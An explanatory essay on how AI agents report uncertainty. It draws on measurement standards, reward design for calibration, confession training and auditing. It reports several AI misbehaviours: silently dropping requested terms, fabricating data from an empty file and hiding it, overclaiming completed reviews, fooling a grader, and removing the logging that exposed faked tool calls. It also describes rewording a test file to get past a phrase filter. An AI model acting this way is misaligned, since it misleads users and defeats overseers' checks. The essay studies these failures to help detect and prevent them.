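NASA's rules would require the agent in the running example to report the two failed models it mentioned only in its log and to give some indication of how much they could matter. The rule about missing evidence would affect more agents. Nearly every paper in *Into the Unknown* would have needed a warning, because the required files were inadequate.

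NASA requires a team to assess and report the quality of its simulation, but doesn't require any particular level. The decision maker judges whether the result is good enough. The same principle is sensible for agents, since a rough estimate can be useful if the user knows it is rough.

### What developers' own rules leave open

AI developers also publish rules for their models. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The constitution lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. It also describes delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as dishonest.

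The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Like Anthropic's constitution, the Model Spec also covers incomplete work, saying that a model should do its best or make clear where it is falling short.

Both developers' rules on incomplete work would cover Claude's removal of the hard variations in Schwartz's project, but they help much less with an ordinary error bar. OpenAI's ranking only works if an answer is either right or wrong. An estimate of 10.0 reported with a standard uncertainty of 0.36, when it should be 0.70, is neither.

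These versions of the two documents don't specify which components an error bar has to include, where a caveat should go, or whether dropping one of several requested checks counts as changing the task. An agent that never considers another model may therefore report intervals that are far too narrow without obviously breaking either document's rules. Measurement standards are useful because they turn a general duty of honesty into specific items that the report must include.

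### A specification for agents

The standards suggest five rules for an agent that reports a quantitative result.

1. Put an itemised error budget in the report. NIST lets a laboratory refer to a published document for the details, provided it stays up to date and matches the procedure in use. An agent's working files rarely meet this condition. They may be incomplete, disappear after the session or fail to match the report. The budget therefore belongs in the document that the user receives.

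2. Give a source for every entry. NIST requires a description of how the laboratory evaluated each component, and NASA wants a record of the reasoning so that the uncertainty is "not simply notional". For an agent, the source could be a line in a results file, a certificate or a published value. If the source is the agent's own judgement, the entry should say so and give the reason.

3. State the correlations, including any that the agent assumed to be zero. The GUM asks for correlations between inputs, but a report that doesn't mention them could mean that the agent checked and found none, or that it never looked. A short reason, such as "different reference data", settles the question.

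4. Give a reason for every exclusion. The GUM allows an analyst to ignore a component that is too small to matter, and NASA recommends recording significant effects that the analysis didn't consider. These are very different kinds of omission, so the agent should distinguish "too small to matter" from "not evaluated".

5. Never remove or weaken a term that the user requested without saying so. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to tell the customer about any deviation from the contract. The notice should be next to the result, because a note in the log is easy to miss.

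The fifth rule still lets an agent disagree with the user, as long as it gives its reasons and a comparison. Badea and colleagues gave both when they replaced a large variation.

These standards barely address choosing an analysis after seeing the result, presumably because a calibration laboratory normally follows a fixed procedure. An agent's report therefore also needs to state when the agent chose the analysis and how many others it tried. Agents' counts of their own tests are too unreliable to use for correcting a p-value, but this information lets readers judge whether to worry that the agent chose the analysis for its result.

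Here is how the running example might look under this specification. The numerical settings, sites and choice of analysis are also made up.

| Entry | Standard uncertainty | Source | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.2 (Type A) | Standard deviation of 2.0 across 100 readings | No correlation found between successive readings |
| Calibration | 0.3 (Type B) | Certificate: 0.6 at two standard deviations | Correlation with the model term assumed to be zero, because the two use different reference data |
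| Model | 0.6 (Type B) | Agent's judgement: bounds of ±1.04 from three alternative models, uniform distribution | Two other models failed to run |
| Numerical settings | Excluded | Stricter settings changed the result by less than 0.01 | Too small to matter |
| Differences between sites | Not evaluated | All readings come from one site | The result applies only to this site |
| Combined | 0.70 | Square root of the sum of squares | 95% interval: 8.6 to 11.4 (k = 2) |
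| Changes to the request | | User asked for five alternative models | Agent completed three |
| Choice of analysis | | Plan written before the agent saw the readings | No other main analysis tried |

The table shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's judgement, which is based on three models instead of five. If one of the failed models would have shifted the result by 1.5, the model term would rise to 0.87 and the total to 0.94. The agent could include this calculation to estimate how much the failure matters.

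Few users will read the whole table, so the summary needs to include the essentials: "The estimate is 10.0, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 11.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model, and two of the five alternative models failed to run. The result is consistent with the theoretical value of 9.1 but does not confirm it." These three sentences avoid all four reporting failures described earlier.

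### Invented numbers

An agent can still fill in an uncertainty budget with invented numbers, and a neat table will make them look more rigorous than a vague caveat would. A good budget depends on honesty and skill, which no format can supply.

Requiring a source makes invented figures easier to catch. If an agent cites a certificate that doesn't exist, a reviewer can find out by looking for it. In the running example, anyone can recalculate the 0.2 from the readings and check the 0.3 against the certificate. But to check the model term, which is the largest, a reviewer has to run the alternative models and consider whether they were the right ones to try.

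A compulsory table might even encourage agents to invent numbers if every line needs one. NASA's third option, a clear statement that no estimate is available, helps prevent this. Agents could abuse it by marking every difficult term "not evaluated", but that would still be better than inventing a value such as 0.1, because the user would see the gaps and could ask for more work.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

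An uncertainty budget also has no line for an unknown effect. The physicists who underestimated their errors in the speed of light could have filled in this table perfectly. The specification shows what an agent knowingly left out but not what it never considered, and a long list may look complete when it isn't.

Adding an arbitrary "unknown effects" term to every uncertainty budget would be a mistake, because the GUM rejects safety margins presented as uncertainty. An extra term is easier to defend if it is based on evidence about the effects the agent tends to miss, such as a record of how much too narrow its intervals have been on similar tasks.

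Comparison with an independent measurement can also expose a missing effect. In the heat-exchanger example, a difference of 12 watts with the same u_val of 3 would put the model error between 6 and 18 watts, a range that excludes zero. The agent would then know that something was missing, but not what. ASME's own worked example, a finned-tube heat exchanger, evaluates one model and then a second that includes the imperfect flow of heat between the fins and the tube. This approach needs a trustworthy experiment, and many of the questions people give agents have no equivalent to compare against.

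### Small tasks

If someone asks an agent for a rough estimate of next month's electricity bill, an eight-line table would be excessive, and the standards allow for less detail. Under the GUM, the amount of detail depends on the intended use of the result. NIST accepts that limited resources may prevent a laboratory from correcting a known systematic effect, but the laboratory should still follow the guidelines on expressing uncertainty as fully as possible.

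For a small task, one sentence can be enough: "About £90, probably between £75 and £110, mainly because I don't know how cold it will be." It gives an interval and the main source of uncertainty. The user can ask for more detail if the answer turns out to matter.

A full uncertainty budget makes sense when an important decision depends on the result, when someone will use the result in another calculation, or when the user asks for one. The agent shouldn't make the final decision about whether a task needs one, because it could avoid an awkward disclosure by classifying the task as minor. At NASA, programme managers and an independent technical authority decide together which simulations the standard covers, and every simulation that supports a critical decision is included.

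The rule against silently removing a requested term should apply to every task, however small. Following it takes one sentence, and only when the agent has changed something.

An uncertainty budget is easier for an agent to produce than for a laboratory, because the agent already has most of the numbers and can write the table automatically. Evaluating the model term takes real work, but an agent that skips it should say so whether or not it writes a table.

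### Do profession-specific instructions help?

One way to teach agents these standards is to give them detailed instructions on how a good scientist in the field works. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested this with a public collection of 503 profiles, each written for a profession such as bioinformatician or climate scientist. A typical profile has about 2,500 words on methods, common mistakes and reporting, including how to express uncertainty. Kassis works for K-Dense, which created the profiles, so the unfavourable results are more credible.

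Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 science questions under five conditions: the matching profile, only that profile's opening sentence, a general guide to scientific rigour, a profile from an unrelated field, and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower with the matching profile than with the one-line instruction (95% interval for the difference: −1.5 to +0.2). The matching profile did no better than the unrelated one, and it made each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

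The profiles did worse when the model worked as an agent. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required analysing data files, the agent solved 56.7% with the one-line instruction and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile, averaged over three runs. The 95% interval for the difference was −16.7 to −3.3 points.

Much of this gap came from agents that ran out of time or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This happened in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 of 180 without it. The system resent the whole profile at every step, which used up the token limit faster. Among attempts that finished in the first run, success rates were almost identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. The profile therefore may not have worsened the agent's reasoning, but there is no sign that it improved it.

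Kassis tested only one model and scored only whether its final answers were right. A profile could lead an agent to report its uncertainty more completely without changing its accuracy, so the test doesn't settle whether instructions based on measurement standards would work.

The results suggest that the specification should be short. There is already some evidence that specific instructions can change what an agent does. For example, the agent in the eye-hospital study nearly always ran diagnostics once the researchers asked for them. The five rules fit in about a hundred words, and an agent needs them mainly when it plans the analysis, so that it saves the right information, and when it writes the report. A program could then reject any report with an empty source column, though it couldn't judge whether the sources were any good.

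## Training models to report uncertainty faithfully

Whether an agent follows a reporting specification depends partly on how its developer trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score doesn't depend on the error bars, this training doesn't teach the model to report them honestly.

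### What graders reward

If a grader gives full marks to any estimate within 5% of the right answer, an agent in the running example gets the same reward whether it reports 10.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 or 0.70, so the extra work needed to find the 0.70 earns nothing. If the grader also rewards results that look precise, the 0.2 scores higher. A grader that judged plots by their appearance would have scored Claude's smoothed curve in Schwartz's project higher than an honest band, though we don't know whether anything like this happened in Claude's training.

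Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a similar argument about factual questions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

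Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so these incentives can matter even if nobody trains on the benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

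Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. Under stated scoring rules, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini.

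The argument applies only partly to error bars. In one of Kalai and colleagues' own examples, which is close to an interval, a test that requires a date rewards "September 30" over "sometime in autumn", even if the model has learned only the season. But an agent that reports a number can give its best estimate and a wide interval together, so it doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining. A grader that checks only the estimate ignores the interval, so overconfidence raises the score only if something else in the grading favours precision. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between large and small errors or between degrees of uncertainty, which are the distinctions error bars are meant to convey.

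### Scores that reward honest answers

A scoring rule gives a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the standard definition of a proper rule. If an answer is right with probability p, and lower scores are better, the rule S is proper if

average of S(p, outcome) ≤ average of S(q, outcome)

for every other probability q that the model could state. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average is

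p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence, q, affects its average score only through (q − p)², where p is its chance of being right. This term is smallest when q equals p. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

An interval needs a different score, one that rewards both coverage and narrowness. A model rewarded only for coverage would do best to report an interval from minus infinity to infinity, and a model rewarded only for narrowness would do best to report an interval of zero width. The interval score described earlier penalizes width and adds a penalty of 2/α for each unit by which the interval misses the true value. A short proof shows that a model scored this way does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

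Let F(x) be the probability that the true value is below x, given all the information available to the model. Suppose the model raises its upper bound U by a tiny amount ε.

1. The interval gets wider, which costs ε.
2. If the true value is above U, the miss gets smaller by ε, which saves (2/α) × ε. The probability of this is 1 − F(U), so the average saving is (2/α) × ε × (1 − F(U)).
3. Raising U is worthwhile until the cost equals the saving, which happens when 1 − F(U) = α/2.

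The same reasoning gives F(L) = α/2 for the lower bound. For a 95% interval, the best bounds leave 2.5% of the probability below the lower bound and 2.5% above the upper bound. These are the model's true quantiles, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Lowering the penalty from 40 points per unit to 10 would train the agent to leave 10% of the probability outside the interval on each side. In the running example, the best-scoring "95%" interval would shrink from ±1.37 to ±0.90 and cover the truth 80% of the time. Doubling the weight on width, with the penalty still at 40, would similarly reduce coverage to 90%.

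*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a model for tabular data to give confidence intervals, using a reward with six terms, including the interval score, a separate term for width, and others for undercoverage and excess width. The terms may balance, but a combination of this kind doesn't automatically keep the guarantee that the interval score has by itself.

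Qin and Andriushchenko point out that taking logarithms is safe because it preserves the order of the values and so doesn't change which bounds are best. However, many effects that agents estimate can be zero or negative, and such values have no logarithm. A developer could instead divide each score by a typical size for the task, provided the agent's answer can't influence that size.

The interval score also rewards good analysis. For a normal distribution, the best achievable average score is proportional to the standard uncertainty, so an agent that finds a way to halve its uncertainty also halves its score.

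### Experiments with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

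They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tested the models on six other question sets on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
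| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without writing about its uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

The model trained only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every answer. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again barely changed.

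Most of the improvement came from the reward. The researchers asked the model that had been trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. This suggests that telling an agent to consider its uncertainty carefully helps much less than training.

Matta and colleagues note that a model which always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. An agent could similarly learn to put the same percentage error on every result. The model trained with RLCR gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the model trained only to answer correctly.

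Researchers have since extended the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers, which is closer to what an interval expresses.

### How a calibration reward can fail

Training with a proper scoring rule can still teach a model to give bad answers, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. The reward for correct answers is meant to prevent this, but it has to be large enough.

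*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when a calibration reward also favors the model's best answer. If the model states its true probability p of being right, the average RLCR reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most. If the Brier score counts double, the average is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. On such hard questions, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0, which earns a reward of 0. The table shows Tan and colleagues' results from training a small Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA.

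| Reward | Average if calibrated | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | p | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus Brier score (RLCR) | p² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the Brier score | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained with the badly designed rewards sometimes just answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That isn't dishonest, but it is useless.

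An agent can't game the interval score in quite the same way, because it has to get close to a particular true value. But the task has to specify which quantity to report. Otherwise the agent could choose one that is easy to estimate precisely, such as the average of the data instead of the effect the user cares about.

Proper scores also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence compared with underconfidence. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence less produced more overconfident models. In the running example, the interval score penalises overconfidence more heavily, since an interval half as wide as it should be has a worse average score (6.2) than one twice as wide as it should be (5.5).

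A mathematical guarantee about the best strategy doesn't ensure that training will find it. Training with one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe still reduced accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easy questions in a set of difficult mathematics problems.

The training algorithm can also make a model overconfident, even when the scoring rule is good. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, collects several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division causes the overconfidence when outcomes are partly random.

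Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model has tried predicting both 75% and 95%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Predicting 95% earns 0.24 more than predicting 75% when the event happens, and 1.61 less when it doesn't. On average it earns 0.13 less, as it should. But dividing by the rewards' standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so training favours the prediction that earns more most often. That is 95%, which earns more 80% of the time.

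Bereket and Leskovec tested this on real experiments by training Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect the activity of others. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division, and at most 0.04 without it or with two other common algorithms. Accuracy was 67–68% in every case, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The same reasoning suggests that the interval score would work badly if only the number of wins counts. Among intervals of nearly the same width, the narrower one scores better whenever the truth is inside, and the wider one scores better whenever it is outside. Training would therefore keep narrowing a "95%" interval until it covered the truth only about half the time. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the score itself would still be proper.

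### Training on numerical predictions

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B to read computer code and predict its running time or memory use, or to read a text description of a molecule and predict properties such as solubility. The model gave 12 predictions for each input during training, and the researchers treated the spread of those predictions as the model's uncertainty.

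A reward based on each prediction's squared error removes this spread, because the same central value maximizes the expected reward for every prediction. Park and colleagues instead scored the 12 predictions as a group, using the continuous ranked probability score. This proper score is the average distance from the predictions to the truth, minus half the average distance between the predictions. Each prediction's reward is the amount by which the group's score would worsen without it.

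For example, suppose the model predicts 3, 4 and 8, and the true value is 5. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, so a reward based on them would discourage the 8 most. With the group score, the rewards are 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 for both the 4 and the 8. The 8 gets this higher reward despite its large error because it is the only prediction above the true value.

After training, the researchers measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%, averaged over five datasets. The gap was 42 percentage points with the squared-error reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers, and 3 with the group score. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 42 points means that most of the intervals were much too narrow. The group score also produced better predictions, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual running times of 0.66, compared with about 0.60 for the other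 two methods.

These results are encouraging for error bars, but the researchers rescaled the intervals from every method after training, so the 3 points don't come from the reward alone. The model also never wrote down an interval. Getting one required running the model many times and measuring the spread, and that spread doesn't explain where the uncertainty comes from.

### Rewarding confessions

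All these rewards require a right answer to compare with the model's. A different approach is to reward the model for disclosing what it did. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession contains:

- a list of the instructions and goals that the answer should have met;
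- an analysis of whether it met each one;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a task and admits it, the model keeps any reward it got for the task and gets another for the confession.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher.

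Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than deceiving the judge, even though the judge can be wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than another attempt at deception.

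In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences with exact numbers of words, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

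Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say it had failed to meet a goal, whereas before training it more often said it was unsure. Results varied between tests, and on a test of deliberate underperformance they seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

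Confessions would suit some of the failures described earlier well. Schwartz asked for hard, jet and soft variations, so a confession would have to list all three and indicate whether the plot included each one. The dropped term would be easy to admit and to check in the log. The judge wouldn't need to know the true size of the uncertainty, so the method could be used for analyses where nobody knows the right answer.

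Confessions would do much less for an agent that never considered an alternative model. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked to confess and leave out problems that nobody knew to ask about. Asking for the error budget, the assumed correlations and the number of analyses tried would at least cover the known ways to lose uncertainty.

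Adding a confession leaves the reward for the main answer unchanged, so if that reward favours tidy results, the agent may learn to put a tidy result in the report and its doubts in the confession. A user who sees only the report would then be no better off. The developer could attach the confession to the report automatically, or give part of the main reward for including the same caveats in the report.

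### From short answers to whole analyses

These experiments cover confidence in short answers, predictions of single numbers, intervals from tables of data, and admissions of having broken instructions. None of them trained a model to produce an error budget, and combining their methods for a full analysis would raise several problems.

The hardest problem is that the true size of a systematic error is rarely known. Developers can simulate data with a known answer, but the agent then learns the size of the errors in the simulations. Suppose the model errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in the training tasks but 0.6 in real work. An agent that learned perfectly from the simulations would report a combined uncertainty of 0.47 in the running example instead of 0.70, and its "95%" intervals would cover the truth about 81% of the time. Training with a proper score makes the agent report honest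 uncertainty on the training tasks, but it can't correct for differences between those tasks and real work.

A score for the final interval also doesn't show whether the budget behind it is right. Swapping the statistical and model terms, to 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, leaves the total at 0.70 and the interval score unchanged. But the swapped budget would lead a user who wanted a more precise result to collect more data, which would barely help. In a simulation, the developer sets each source of error and could score the entries separately.

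On the other hand, an interval score could discourage selective reporting without anyone having to detect it. In the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna's intervals missed the true effect 98% of the time because it chose which result to report. An interval score would have penalized every miss, however sound the analysis looked. To use the score this way, a developer would have to let the agent choose among outcomes while making sure that an easy outcome didn't earn a better score.

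Training on long tasks also takes a lot of agent time. Moreno and colleagues' particle physics analyses each took about ten hours. Damani and colleagues' training set has 20,000 questions, and attempting that many analyses once each would take about 200,000 hours. Each analysis also gives little information about whether the agent's intervals are the right width, because a well-calibrated 95% interval misses the true value only about 5% of the time. Asking for intervals on many quantities within each task would provide more information.

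It is also unclear how well calibration on short questions would transfer to such work. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other questions, even though these were also short and had definite answers. Analyzing a dataset differs much more from the training material, and errors build up over many steps.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents on longer tasks, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. At each of up to 30 steps, the agent chooses an action and states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. This is closer to an agent's ordinary work, because the stated probability has to account for mistakes the agent has already made and those it may still make. But the simulation can check at the end whether the agent succeeded, whereas an analysis of real data usually ends without anyone knowing how far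 the estimate is from the truth.

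## Auditing the uncertainty an agent reports

No training method guarantees honest error bars, so someone still has to check them. Going through a single report's files and error budget can reveal a missing term, but it can't measure coverage, which is how often the agent's intervals contain the truth. To measure coverage, you can give the agent many tasks with known answers and count how often its intervals contain them. Even an agent that does well on this test can still drop a term from its next report.

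### Checking a single report

For a report that supports an important decision, a reasonable audit has four steps.

1. Rerun the code, and check that it gives the reported estimate and uncertainty.
2. Trace each number in the report to the output file and the run that produced it.
3. Compare the error budget with those of similar published analyses, and list any components that the agent's budget lacks.
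4. Put each missing or excluded component back, first one at a time and then all together, and see whether the conclusion survives.

Rerunning the agent's code is the easiest step in the audit but proves the least. If the agent left out the term for model uncertainty, it will be missing from the rerun too.

The fourth step matters most. In the running example, the estimate conflicts with theory only if the agent leaves out the model term.

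The size of the missing term is often unknown, but the auditor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The gap of 0.9 between the estimate and theory stops being significant at the 5% level once the total uncertainty exceeds 0.9/1.96 = 0.459. The statistical and calibration terms combine to 0.361, so the missing term would have to exceed √(0.459² − 0.361²) = 0.28. Judging whether the model uncertainty could plausibly be that large is easier than estimating its size.

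An audit can take much less time than the work it checks. In Lee and colleagues' *Into the Unknown*, producing 135 papers took 1,943 hours of agent time, and grading them took 63 hours.

### Reading the report or running the code

Agents can do much of this auditing themselves, but they do it much better when they run the code. The evidence comes from an experiment that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe in *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at about four cents each.

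The journal's ordinary referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. This is a problem for uncertainty reporting, because an agent that lists its omissions, as measurement standards require, would get about as many objections from such a referee as one that hides them.

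A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Like the fourth step of the audit, the scripts replaced an argument about whether a weakness matters with a calculation.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' research. That comparison used two Gemini models that read only the text. Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory's replication pipeline. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a simple test with scrambled words. A high rigour score from a text-only judge is therefore weak evidence that the error bars are right.

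An auditing agent's own work also needs checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59–96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A log of which files the agent opened is better evidence than its statement that it checked everything.

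### What a provenance ledger proves

The agents in the 936-agent experiment kept a provenance ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When other agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

The agents were much less reliable at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (returned when a service gets too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger can't catch such mistakes, because the numbers are in the files.

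*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) went further by requiring the numbers in a report to be traceable before the report can be submitted. The pipeline analyses data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays. A program called the validator accepts a number only if it appears in the output of an approved tool or in the user's request, or if the report says where to find it in a published paper. Output from a failed run, from simulated data or from code that an agent typed into a shell doesn't count.

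The rule worked as intended in one run. An agent calculated two required values in a shell without subtracting the background, and the final report listed both as not measured.

Agents can also write new tools for the pipeline, but each tool must pass automatic checks and a code review by a model from a different company. Zhou planted 65 defects to test these safeguards. The automatic checks missed 47, and the reviewer caught all but one of them. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, mostly because it found their tests inadequate, though many of these objections were fair.

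One automatic check searches for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. It rejected a test file that contained the word "synthetic", so the coding agent reworded the text and resubmitted the file. The file still used made-up tables, which is normal in a software test, but an agent could hide a real fabrication in the same way.

Zhou acknowledges that provenance establishes where a number came from, not whether it is correct. Three problems in the pipeline's own work illustrate the difference for uncertainties:

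- A trusted, human-written program added uncertainties where it should have added variances. With two equal independent uncertainties, this makes the total 1.4 times too large. A person noticed the mistake, but the validator would have accepted the wrong total because an approved tool had produced it.
- The pipeline searched for a time lag between two measures of polarisation, and its best candidate had a p-value of 0.006. After allowing for the 12 tests it had run, it raised this to 0.07 and correctly declined to claim a detection. But it had calculated the original p-value by shuffling the measurements in time. Shuffling ignores any relationship between neighbouring measurements, so even the corrected value may be too small.
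- The pipeline reproduced 14 published quantities for Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star, and all 14 agreed within three standard deviations. This sounds reassuring, but six of the pulls were below −2, when fewer than one of 14 independent pulls should be that far from zero in either direction.

The third problem is worse than the pulls suggest, because both results came from the same observations and their statistical errors should mostly cancel when the two are compared. The pipeline's average polarisation was 3.46% and the published value was 3.95%, each with an uncertainty of 0.17 percentage points, so the gap is nearly three times either uncertainty. The pipeline reported the gap but didn't explain it. A related project traced it to how the analysis weights individual X-rays, a choice that the reported uncertainty doesn't cover.

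The validator also checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so it could accept the kind of misattributed number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. A ledger needs to record what each number measures as well as its location.

The ledger has to be kept where the agent can't access it. Zhou describes an earlier experiment in which researchers scored a self-modifying coding agent on how rarely its model faked tool calls. The agent removed the logging that exposed the fakes and got a perfect score, but its model kept faking calls. Zhou's own pipeline keeps the code for its checks where the agents can't access it.

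### Invented data with real files

A fabricated number can trace back to a file that looks legitimate. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks that they could not complete honestly, so the right response was to say so. In one task, the data file had column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. The script that generated the fake data was named and structured like an ordinary preprocessing step.

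An auditor who traced the 62.3°C to its file would have found it there, so auditors have to trace a figure back to data that the agent did not create. A simple safeguard is to record the size and a digital fingerprint of every input file before the agent starts. With that record, an auditor would immediately catch a report based on 2,400 rows supposedly read from an empty file.

Yang and colleagues tested each model on three tasks with missing data, running each task three times, with two versions of the instructions. One version forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and the other left out this rule.

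| Instructions | Runs with synthetic data | Runs with undisclosed synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must not stop or report failure | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 13 of 63 (20.6%) |
| No such rule | 35 of 63 (55.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

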